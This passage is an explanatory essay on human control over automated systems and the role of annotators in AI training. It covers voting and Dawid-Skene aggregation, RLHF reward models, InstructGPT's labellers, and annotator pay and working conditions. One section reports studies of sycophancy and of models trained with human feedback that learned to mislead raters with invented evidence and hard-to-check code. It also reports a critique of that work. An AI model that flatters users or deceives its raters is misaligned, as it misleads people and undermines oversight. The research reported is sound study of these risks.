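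Reviewers who can replace a yes with a no, like A, B and C, are in the second group. Human limits matter as well as the mathematics. A program could ask a driver 20 yes-or-no questions or offer one list with a route for every combination of answers. In principle these allow the same choices, but no driver could use a list of 2²⁰ entries, which is more than a million.

"Trivial" describes the person's part in the computation, not its importance. A soldier who can only call off an attack is trivially monitoring it, but may save a life by stopping it. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the power to stop a system can be crucial for safety.

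They classify the case of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 as trivial monitoring. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the collion but kept misclassifying her. It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact and warned the safety driver with 0.2 seconds left. The driver, who had been looking down, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The classification is debatable, because the driver could steer the car as well as stop it. The driver seems to have had a real option but, once the warning came, no time to use it. The formal type describes what a person's answer could change, but conditions like those of Sterz and colleagues are needed to establish whether the person can give a considered answer.

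Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because it gives the human the most influence and makes the system easier to explain. Each real query reveals something about what the program is doing at that point, so one large black box becomes several smaller ones. But after a long exchange, it is hard to tell which answer or computation led to a bad result. When a person only gives a single approval at the end, it is clear who approved the result, but that person may have little idea how the machine reached it. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between responsibility and explainability unavoidable.

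The argument is convincing as a tendency. Investigators could reduce that tendency by replaying a recorded session with one answer changed to see whether the result changes. But a different answer might have led to different questions, and no one can know how the person would have answered those. The meaning of "responsibility" also matters. A single approval makes a person easy to identify, as Uber's driver was. But if responsibility requires knowledge, as Sterz and colleagues hold, someone who has answered many informative questions may be more responsible than someone who clicked once, even if their share in the result is harder to trace.

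### Control from a distance

So far, a person has counted as having influence if they act or could act. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that being present or contributing causally is not enough for control, and that the person in control need not be near the decision. For example, a soldier who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on helps to cause an attack without controlling it in the relevant sense. They developed their account for autonomous weapons but meant it to apply more widely.

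Their first condition is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts. They adapt a counterfactual test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which checks whether the system would have behaved differently in the right way if the facts or reasons had been different. Their example is an image classifier that correctly separated wolves from huskies, but did so by detecting snow. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so the classifier would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

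The same test separates reviewers A and D, whose records matched until the machine went wrong. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, control under tracking depends mainly on whether a system's behaviour varies with people's reasons. Classic engineering theories looked instead at the causal link between controller and machine. The people whose reasons count can be designers, programmers or legislators. Even planners could help keep an automated car under control by giving it a separate lane, so that it never meets the cyclists it cannot handle.

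The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Neither group meets both requirements, so nobody is in control.

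This account can include people whom Brennan-Marquez and colleagues leave out, but it does not automatically include annotators. A worker who labels images without knowing what they are for would fail both halves of the tracing condition, however much the labels affected the model.

Control in this sense does not make a system good either. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may satisfy both conditions, because the weapon does what the commander wants. Sterz and colleagues, however, would call a reviewer with such aims ineffective.

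Tracking can also support taking control away from the person at the controls. Kozlovski recounts an example by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio in which Lucy takes over the steering of her automated car on the way home. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes control back, because safety ranks above her wish to drive. On this view, the car remains under meaningful human control even when it overrides the only person in it. That is defensible if safety is among the human reasons that should prevail, but it is far from the ordinary meaning of "control".

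### Whose reasons?

An effect that responds to good reasons requires some agreement on what those reasons are. Kozlovski's main objection to the tracking condition is that reasons often don't single out one best choice. A person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better but that they aren't exactly equal. The same can happen with two job applicants who have very different strengths. In such cases, where a reviewer may have the most real discretion, an override is neither a correction nor a mistake, so a count of errors would miss it.

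Even when there is a best choice, people in different positions may disagree about it. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, distinguish *strategic* decision-makers, such as politicians who choose an algorithm to serve long-term goals, from *practical* decision-makers, who decide individual cases. In an employment service, the strategic decision-makers might want to lower unemployment and treat different groups fairly. An algorithm predicts each job seeker's chances and recommends, for example, whether to pay for a course. The caseworker, as the practical decision-maker, makes the final decision.

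Tschiatschek and colleagues tested how much a reviewer's final say could matter, using a standard dataset of 506 housing records in place of data on job seekers. They trained a model to predict whether house prices were above the median, with penalties if its decisions depended on a town's share of Black residents or its property tax rate. The weights of these penalties represented the strategic decision-makers' values. A wide range of other weights changed at most 1% of the decisions, or about five of the 506. A reviewer could therefore turn the results of one set of values into those of another by changing only those few decisions.

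In a second test, the researchers changed some of the model's decisions to match the recorded outcomes, as an expert familiar with the outcomes of similar cases might. On average, the fairness measures worsened as they corrected more decisions, which they attribute to bias in the data. Reviewer C might also make the decisions less fair by correcting 70 "errors" if the record that defines an error reflects past discrimination. No caseworkers took part in these tests, so the results show the effect a few overrides can have but not how officials actually behave.

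Tschiatschek and colleagues conclude that a reviewer can have too much influence as well as too little, and that only strategic decision-makers should have the power to set long-term goals. There is a good democratic argument for this if those goals come from an elected government. But Tschiatschek and colleagues also point out that a caseworker meets the job seeker and may learn things that are missing from the algorithm's data. The caseworker can use this information to make a better decision or to act on a prejudice, and the record would show an override in both cases.

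## How does an annotator's judgement reach the model?

An annotator's label goes through several steps before it reaches a model, whereas a caseworker's override changes one decision at once. After those steps, the label may have a large effect or none. For example, a worker labelling emails for a spam filter may be told that spam is advertising the recipient did not ask for. The worker sees an email advertising cheap flights but cannot see whether the recipient joined the airline's mailing list, so they guess that the recipient did not and click "spam". The company checks how reliable the worker is, combines the label with other workers' labels for the same email, and trains the filter on the combined label.

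### Instructions and quality checks

An instruction sheet settles cases on which sensible people would differ. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes long excerpts from the sheet given to workers who helped train InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The workers compared several answers to the same request, looking for ones that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and the sheet gave examples of each. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for instance, a truthful answer has to reject the premise. In borderline cases, workers had to consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

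Workers were instructed to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and later to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. The same worker could therefore follow the instructions both times and make opposite choices between the same two answers. So a label partly records the view of whoever wrote the instructions.

*Trustworthy Human Computation* (Kashima, Oyama and colleagues, 2022) surveys the usual checks on workers. Many platforms let a company hire only people whose past work had a high approval rate. A company can also mix in test questions whose answers it already knows. Someone who clicks at random will get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so a worker who gets nearly all of them wrong has probably misread the task. In one case, some workers who were asked to tick the normal emails ticked the junk instead. Their labels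 were still useful because the company could reverse them.

Test questions measure whether workers agree with the company. If the company's own answer for the flight advertisement is "not spam", it counts a worker's guess of "spam" as an error, even though the email doesn't contain enough information to decide.

### Majority voting

People make mistakes, so companies often ask several workers about the same item and take the majority's answer. Suppose each worker is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. With three workers, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

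0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

By majority vote, three workers who are each right 80% of the time choose the correct label 89.6% of the time. But a particular worker's vote decides the label only if the other two disagree, which has a probability of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. For the other 68% of items, the label would be the same whatever that worker chose.

| Workers per item | Majority is right | One particular vote is decisive |
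|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 32% |
| 5 | 94.2% | about 15% |
| 7 | 96.7% | about 8% |

Better aggregation leaves each person less influence. This is partly intended, since it also limits the damage a careless worker can do. With three workers, a decisive vote produces the right label for 25.6% of all items and the wrong one for 6.4%. Even in groups of five, someone who labels 10,000 emails will decide about 1,500 of the labels.

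Taking a majority vote among workers doesn't always improve accuracy. If five workers all misread the same ambiguous sentence in the instructions, their five votes give no more information than one. Voting lowers accuracy when most people get a question wrong. If three workers answer independently and each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

A company can save money by asking for more answers only where the first ones leave doubt, a method that Kashima and colleagues also describe. In the example with three workers, it could ask two workers first and bring in the third only if they disagree. The result is still right 89.6% of the time but takes an average of 2.32 answers per email instead of three. The third worker sees only the disputed emails and decides every one of them.

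### Weighing workers by their errors

A majority vote counts all workers equally. The 1979 Dawid-Skene model instead estimates how reliable each worker is, without needing test questions. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers. Their model later became a standard crowdsourcing tool.

The model has a table of error rates for each worker, which shows how often the worker chooses each possible label for each true label. Suppose a cautious worker catches 95% of real spam but also marks 30% of genuine emails as spam. This worker's "spam" click is weak evidence, because it is only about three times as likely for spam as for a genuine email (0.95/0.30). A "not spam" click is much stronger evidence, because it is 14 times as likely for a genuine email as for spam (0.70/0.05).

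Nobody knows the error rates or the true labels at the start, so the computer estimates both in turn:

1. It starts with provisional labels, for example those of the majority.
2. It estimates each worker's error rates as if the provisional labels were right.
3. It uses these rates to recalculate how probable each label is for each item.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the numbers hardly change.

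*Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) shows that the model combines annotators' labels by weighted vote. In the simplest case, with two equally common labels and an annotator who is right with probability *p* whichever label is true, the weight is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). An annotator who clicks at random has a weight of zero. One who is right only 10% of the time has a negative weight, so their "spam" counts as evidence for "not spam".

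Suppose Ana is right 95% of the time, and Ben and Carl 65% each. Ana's weight is 2.94, while Ben and Carl have 0.62 each, or 1.24 together, so the weighted vote always follows Ana. It is right 95% of the time, compared with 85.5% for a simple majority of the three. Ben and Carl can no longer change any label, although they still do the work and the computer needs their answers to estimate how accurate Ana is.

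The full model needs a lot of data. With ten categories, each worker's table contains 90 separate error rates, and *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the model often fits accidental patterns in small datasets. Simpler versions use as little as one number per worker. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) proposes using the workers' tables to decide which workers need training and where the guidelines need revising.

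Like majority voting, the model assumes that workers make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed, so two workers who copy from each other would look more reliable than they are. The model also assumes that each item has a true label, which is a much bigger assumption when workers are labelling insults than when they are labelling traffic lights.

### Who chooses the question?

So far the company has decided in advance which emails to label. In *active learning*, the program selects them as it goes along, usually picking those the current model is least certain about. This can save a lot of work. In an idealised case, 1,000 emails are lined up from least to most suspicious, and all those past a certain point, but none before it, are spam. Labelling every email takes 1,000 answers. A program that requests a label for the middle email, discards the half whose labels that answer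 settles, and repeats the process will find the point after about ten answers.

Each of those answers has far more influence than a vote in a group of five, and each mistake does more harm. If the annotator is right 80% of the time, the chance of ten right answers in a row is about 11%. Asking five people each time and following the majority raises this to 55%, but requires 50 answers. Practical systems tolerate errors better than this simple search, but the same trade-off applies.

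The annotator also doesn't choose which cases to review. If a model is confident but wrong about a new kind of fraud, a program that selects only uncertain cases may never show one to a person who would recognise it.

*Interactive learning* gives the person more control. They try the filter, notice a mistake, correct it, and see the effect within seconds or minutes, so they can choose what to correct next. *Machine teaching* goes further by letting a person who already understands the task choose the examples. A teacher who knows where spam begins in the line of 1,000 emails needs only two examples, the last genuine email and the first spam. But the teacher has to know the answer in advance, and to know what the program will learn from the examples.

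### From preferences to a reward

An annotator can label an email as spam to train a filter, but a request for a short story has no single correct answer. Developers of language models therefore ask annotators which of two answers is better. The annotator's choice is called a preference label, and training on these labels is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues started with GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next word of text from the internet. Annotators first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same request. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

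The comparisons train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives each answer a score, *r*. The difference between two scores determines how likely an annotator is to prefer the first answer:

P(first answer preferred) = sigmoid(*r*₁ − *r*₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. During training, the computer adjusts the reward model to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicted the annotator's choice:

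loss = −log sigmoid(*r* of the preferred answer − *r* of the other answer)

| *r*₁ − *r*₂ | P(first preferred) | Loss if the annotator chose the first | Loss if the annotator chose the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

An annotator's choice hardly changes the reward model if the model already predicted it. If the choice contradicts a confident prediction, the model changes a lot, whether the annotator has noticed something new or clicked the wrong button.

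In the last stage, the language model answers requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. No annotator reads these answers as the model produces them. InstructGPT went through about 256,000 rounds of this process, using about 31,000 different requests, so through their comparisons the annotators shaped its answers to many requests they had never seen.

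A language model trained only for a high score might find odd answers that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model that had imitated the annotators' examples. Leaving aside a further term that preserves general skills, training tries to maximise the average of

*r* − β × log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

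where β sets the strength of the penalty. This has a surprising consequence for minorities. Suppose seven in ten annotators prefer a blunt answer and three prefer a gentle one. The reward model fits this best with a difference of log(7/3), or about 0.85. If the language model was equally likely to give either answer at first, and training continued until no improvement was possible, the odds of a blunt answer would be e^(0.85/β) to one. With β = 1, that is 7 to 3, which matches the annotators. With β = 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, the odds are more than a billion billion to one. Actual training stops well short of that point, but it pushes in the same direction. The reward model records that 30% disagreed, and the language model learns to ignore them.

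### Who the labellers were

About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, produced the InstructGPT data. To get the job, they took a test that compared their rankings and their flags for sensitive content with those of the researchers, with a loose cutoff at 75% agreement. The researchers' judgement therefore affected the data before labelling began.

Nineteen labellers answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. More than 96% of the data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly the labellers and researchers, rather than with "human values" in general.

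As a group, these few people had a large influence. Labellers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Labellers who had produced no training data liked the new models about as much, so the annotators were not just approving of their own taste.

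Any one labeller probably had much less influence. Ouyang and colleagues divided the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of the choices of the labellers they were trained on and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out. Much of what the reward models learned was therefore common to the groups, and they would have learned it without any particular labeller.

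### What companies disclose now

Much less is public about the annotators behind newer models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the indicators and the set of companies also changed. Three of the indicators cover the sources of new human-generated data, the instructions given to the people who produce it, and those people's pay, location and protections.

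Anthropic scored zero on all three. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the same project, says the company explained that it uses internal teams and outside vendors and that further details are proprietary. Anthropic did publish standards for the wellbeing of crowdworkers. It had also published instructions for annotators in earlier research, but the assessors could not tell whether it still used them.

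The position was similar in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes workers on data platforms who select preferred answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions data that the company and its vendors created, including examples of office work by "experienced professionals". It also lists data written by other models. Neither company's account of this human work gives the number of annotators or how often they agree.

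The change of task affects how much influence an annotator has, because a professional who writes an example answer puts their own knowledge into the data, while someone who compares two answers can only choose between what the model has already written. Without figures from the companies, outsiders cannot tell how much of each kind of work goes into a current model.

### Is disagreement an error?

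InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Labellers who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test agreed on 77.3%. Researchers on an earlier summarising project had agreed with each other at a similar rate, 73%.

Labellers can disagree because they make mistakes or because their tastes differ, and an agreement rate does not distinguish the two. If every comparison has a better answer and each labeller independently finds it 84% of the time, two labellers will agree on about 73% of comparisons (0.84² + 0.16²). They will also agree about 73% of the time if everyone agrees on 45% of comparisons and the other 55% are matters of taste on which people split evenly (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5). More votes would find the better answer in the first case, but in the second the result depends on who is asked. One way to tell the cases apart is to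 give people the same comparison again later, because they are more likely to repeat a choice based on taste than a mistake.

Kashima and colleagues mostly treat such differences as a quality problem. They cite a 2019 study by Demartini that found workers' personal attributes affected their results on a fact-checking task. A company has good reason to try to remove that effect when workers check facts, because a claim that can be checked has a right answer, but less reason when they judge whether a remark is insulting.

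Suppose ten annotators rate a comment containing a slang word. Seven find it harmless, but the other three, who belong to the group the word targets, call it an insult. A majority vote discards their view. If this happens often, the Dawid-Skene model may also give the three less weight on other comments, because it estimates that they are frequently mistaken. That would be right if they had misunderstood the task, but nobody can tell from the labels alone whether they did.

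*Jury Learning* (2022) offers a way to keep the minority's judgement. Its model predicts how each annotator would rate a new item, without first merging their ratings. A developer can then choose a "jury" of annotators and get its predicted verdict. In a test on 550 juries of ten, the predictions differed from the juries' actual average rating by 0.27 points on average, compared with 0.41 for a conventional model trained on combined ratings. *Jury Learning* attributes the improvement to the strong effect each annotator's identity had on the verdict of such a small group.

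To predict what individual annotators would decide, a company has to record who gave each label. *Venire* (2024), which describes a panel system for online moderators, contrasts this with a simpler approach that predicts only how much people will disagree. The simpler approach requires several labels per item, but no record of who gave them. It could send contested comments to a group of people without predicting what any of them would decide.

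Jury learning also moves influence from the annotators to whoever selects the jury. If a platform chooses all ten jurors from the seven-in-ten majority, the model still stores the minority's judgements, but they don't affect the result.

### Do raters reward the wrong answers?

The quality of annotators' preferences limits how good preference training can be. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. Optimising models for such preferences sometimes made them less truthful. A model that tells users what they want to hear is called *sycophantic*.

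In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, and later withdrew it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that when a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", the model replied that this was incredibly powerful. The case doesn't show how much of the flattery came from annotators, because companies also train on ratings from ordinary users, who may reward flattery for different reasons.

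More troublingly, training may teach a model to hide its mistakes from the people who rate it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In another task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on test cases of their own.

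Preference training raised people's approval rate for outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but barely improved correctness. The raters also became worse at spotting errors. In the question-answering set-up with a reward model made for that task, they approved 41.0% of the wrong answers before preference training and 65.1% afterwards. The model learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. In the programming task, it wrote partly wrong programs that were harder to read and passed the simple tests people tended to try.

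The raters worked under hard conditions. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or fragments of words, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. Even before the model had preference training, the raters misjudged its answers more than 40% of the time, when guessing would be wrong half the time. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they lacked epistemic access. Many annotators do work under time pressure, so these conditions are fairly realistic, but people with more time might have been harder to fool.

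A more serious objection concerns the training itself. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined Wen and colleagues' code and found that the reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. The language model was given only the beginning of each passage, which in 86–88% of cases was not enough to determine the answer. A model trained under these conditions cannot learn to be right, so it can learn little except how to be persuasive.

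When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model, let it reason before answering and supplied the full passages, preference training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original set-up, accuracy had stayed around 50%. They changed several things at once, but accuracy stayed close to chance when they ran the newer model with the old, shortened passages, so the missing text mattered. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the reward model's limited information as realistic, because human raters often lack the full text too.

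The objection greatly weakens the question-answering result as evidence about ordinary preference training. It does less to weaken the programming result, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how strong that incentive is when annotators and models have the information they need. Their corrected run included no human raters, so it cannot show how many of the remaining 28% of wrong answers people would have approved.

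## Who does the annotation, and how much say do they have?

Annotators include web users who may not know they are labelling anything, people who earn a dollar or two an hour, and former bankers who earn $150 an hour. Their labels determine much of what a model learns, but an annotator can produce thousands of labels without any say in what the labels mean.

### Users who label for free

In 2003, the computer scientist Luis von Ahn turned labelling into an online game. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) describes the ESP Game, which showed two strangers the same picture and asked each to guess what the other was typing. They couldn't communicate, so the easiest way to match was to describe the picture. If both typed "dog", the game stored "dog" as a label and could ban the word so that later pairs had to find another. In four months, 13,630 players produced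 almost 1.3 million labels. Players could type anything, but a word counted only if their partner typed it too, so the game favoured obvious descriptions over unusual ones that were just as true.

Von Ahn and colleagues later built reCAPTCHA, which collected labels from people who were trying to do something else, such as open an email account. Websites used it to keep out automated programs by asking visitors to type two distorted words. One word had a known answer, and the other came from a scanned book or newspaper and was one that text-recognition software couldn't read reliably. Visitors didn't know which was which, so they had to try both. If they typed the known word correctly, the system treated them as human and recorded their reading of the other. Companies check paid workers in the same way when they mix in test questions.

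A reading of a word needed at least 2.5 votes to be accepted. Each person's answer counted as one vote and each program's guess as half a vote, so two people who agreed with one program were enough. In a test on old newspaper articles, the method got 99.1% of words right, compared with 83.5% for standard software. Its weak point was that a visitor who could tell which word was already known could pass by typing that word and any nonsense for the other.

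The reCAPTCHA puzzle carried the slogan "stop spam, read books", so an attentive visitor could work out what the typing was for. But anyone who didn't want to take part had to leave the website. A Gmail user sued Google, which had bought reCAPTCHA, over this unpaid transcription, but a federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2016.

Reporting spam is easier to refuse, since nobody has to click the button. Google tells users on its Gmail help page that it receives a copy of any email they report and may analyse it.

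With chatbots, the default matters most. According to OpenAI's help pages in 2025, the company could train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user switched off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". Even with the setting off, OpenAI could train on a whole conversation if the user rated an answer in it. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking people with personal Claude accounts whether it could train on their new conversations, with the switch set to "on" by default. Users can refuse in both cases, but someone who clicks past the notice has agreed without making much of a choice. A thumbs-down also gives little information, because it doesn't show which part of the answer was bad.

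### What paid annotators earn

Crowdworkers usually earn a fixed amount per task, so their hourly pay depends on how long they spend finding and doing each one. Hara and colleagues measured both in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2018). A browser extension recorded 2,676 workers as they worked on 3.8 million tasks on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The average client paid more than $11 an hour, but clients who paid little posted far more work. These records are about ten years old.

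More recent figures come mostly from surveys. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed American data workers. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who use online platforms there, and *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) includes a survey of data workers in Kenya.

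| | United States | Egypt | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April to July 2025 | Published 2025 | December 2025 |
| Respondents | 160 | About 600 to 700 for most questions | 134 |
| Pay | Median of $15 an hour | Average of $1.22 an hour, or $58.76 a month | Most common band: $200–300 a month |
| Hours | Median of 29 paid hours a week | Average of 12.3 hours a week | About half work 40–60 hours a week |
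| For comparison | Median paid hours and wage give $22,620 a year | National minimum wage: $147 a month | National average: $540 a month |

The American survey recruited people through social media and worker networks, and the Kenyan one through a workers' collective, so both probably attracted people with complaints. The American report is also inconsistent in places. It gives the share of independent contractors as 23% in one passage and 19% in another. The figures are good evidence that such conditions exist but weaker evidence of how common they are.

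Hourly rates usually leave out unpaid time. Two thirds of the American respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone who is paid $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight hours unpaid averages $11.76 an hour. Unpaid training also lowers average pay. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, a British worker for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. He earned $15 an hour for 36 hours of work but nothing for 12 hours of training, which lowered his average to $11.25, below the national minimum wage.

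Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions about wage theft. The platform's general manager has said that tens of thousands of contributors earned hundreds of millions of dollars in a year, and that the work is a flexible way to earn extra income. Those totals may well be right, but they don't show whether anyone earned the minimum wage, because they don't include the hours worked.

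The Egyptian respondents' average monthly earnings were well under half the minimum wage, but they worked only 12.3 hours a week on average, and nearly half had another job. At $1.22 an hour, slightly above the average Egyptian hourly rate, a 40-hour week would bring in about $211 a month, more than the minimum wage. The bigger problem seems to be getting enough work. When Raymond and colleagues grouped people by how much their platform income varied over three months, the largest group had extreme swings. Three quarters of respondents nevertheless depended on this income to pay their bills.

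Workers can also lose access to the work suddenly. In the American survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, most of them without pay. One Outlier worker appealed, got what looked like an automated reply, and stayed suspended for three months until a manager who knew the worker stepped in.

### Disturbing material

Some annotators spend their days looking at violence and abuse to help models and platforms filter it out. A TIME investigation made this work widely known. The investigation found that Kenyan workers typically earned less than $2 an hour for cleaning offensive content out of text for ChatGPT, according to UCLA Anderson Review. They worked for Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm.

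In the Kenyan survey of December 2025, 89 of the 134 respondents saw graphic content at work, and 60 saw it every day. Those who saw more of it did not earn more, even after the researchers accounted for hours and experience. Half of the respondents did content moderation, so the figures probably overstate exposure among people who only label data.

American workers described similar tasks. One who rated content for the outsourcing company Telus said it included videos of people dying and cats being tortured. Of those surveyed, 62% said their employer offered no mental health support. Most said they could opt out of sensitive content or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they did not sign the consent form. Even workers who are free to opt out may lose money by doing so, since there may be no other tasks available.

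*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of earlier research, reports that several industry teams have revised annotators' pay, offered mental health resources and improved communication between annotators and engineers. This shows that better conditions are feasible, but the review gives no figure for how many annotators have benefited.

### Why people take the work

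Many workers want to keep these jobs. Americans in the survey valued being able to work from home at hours they chose, especially if they were ill, disabled or caring for someone. About a third reported a disability. Several said the job would suit them well if the pay and conditions improved.

In poorer countries, the alternatives to annotation can be much worse. Venezuelan platform workers interviewed in 2020 and 2021 earned about $20 a week, when the country's minimum wage was worth roughly $1 a month. At an Argentine outsourcing firm that paid the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour in 2019, all the workers interviewed were satisfied because their earlier jobs had been worse. One, whose mother had just lost a cleaning job, said she now had "a desk, a future".

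Such satisfaction is real, but it depends on what other work is available. Mira Wallis, a researcher in Berlin, told AlgorithmWatch that for some people the work is "the best of bad alternatives". Having few alternatives also weakens workers' position when they disagree with a client. One Venezuelan worker, who said the platform was her only income, had good reason not to argue about a label. She had diabetes, paid for her own insulin and could not risk working outside during the pandemic.

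### The market for specialists

As models have improved, companies have looked for people who can still find the models' mistakes. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. The same month, Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers, said it paid its experts over $85 an hour on average.

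In the American survey, few workers with advanced degrees described anything like this. A biologist with a PhD said that a company had recruited people with doctorates and, apart from one task, given them the same work as everyone else. Another worker, a business expert, had an answer marked down by someone without that expertise. When workers appealed a mark, managers told them to raise their average by completing more tasks, and did not reconsider the mark.

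Google also changed how its raters should handle topics they don't understand. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, raters of specialised answers could previously skip an answer if they lacked the "critical expertise" to judge it. From late 2024, Google encouraged them to rate the parts they did understand. A rater without medical training can still judge whether a medical answer is clearly written, but a high rating for clarity may help train a model to give clear but wrong answers.

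Developers have also become more distant from annotators. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) traces this change at Anthropic. In 2022, the company hired experienced American workers on Mechanical Turk, chose the most prolific, and later recruited others through Upwork. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, it used data work platforms, which hire and manage the workers themselves.

Each extra company can take a share of the pay. GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company, employed about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google, according to *The Nation*. Those hired through staffing agencies earned about two thirds as much as their colleagues. Google told *Wired* in September 2025 that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were the employers and therefore responsible for working conditions. That may be correct contractually, but Google can influence those conditions through what it pays and the deadlines it sets. One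 worker said the man in charge of Google rating projects had told raters to get faster or lose their jobs.

### Who decides what a label means?

The sociologist Milagros Miceli has studied annotators at work in several countries. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), she and her co-authors investigated who decides how to interpret an image by observing two outsourcing companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and conducting 24 interviews.

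In one project in Sofia, annotators labelled faces for a facial recognition system. The client instructed them by email to choose an age group, "male" or "female", and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. Almost all the company's annotators were refugees from the Middle East, and the list had no obvious category for many of them. But the annotators told researchers that the work was easy, and the one who managed the project said nobody had asked him any questions about it.

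The researchers conclude that annotators mostly see the client's categories as natural rather than imposed. Another explanation is that people who need work don't question the person paying for it, especially when an outsider is asking. The interviews cannot fully distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the annotators label the data according to the client's view of ethnicity, which they did not choose.

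A project in Buenos Aires gave annotators more freedom. They had to count the vehicles that drove into a petrol station and invent the categories themselves. They began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added others, and debated whether an SUV was a car. Several were uncomfortable choosing categories without knowing what the client expected. Even with this freedom, the team tried to guess what the client would value most, according to the quality analyst.

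Strict instructions help annotators label consistently. If one annotator labels a police car as a "car" and another as an "emergency vehicle", a model will learn neither category well. Annotators at both companies also said that clear instructions and fewer categories made their work easier. The case for strict instructions is stronger for vehicles, where a self-driving car company knows which distinctions its product needs, than for ethnicity or insults, where the client may know less than the annotator.

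### When a worker thinks the instruction is wrong

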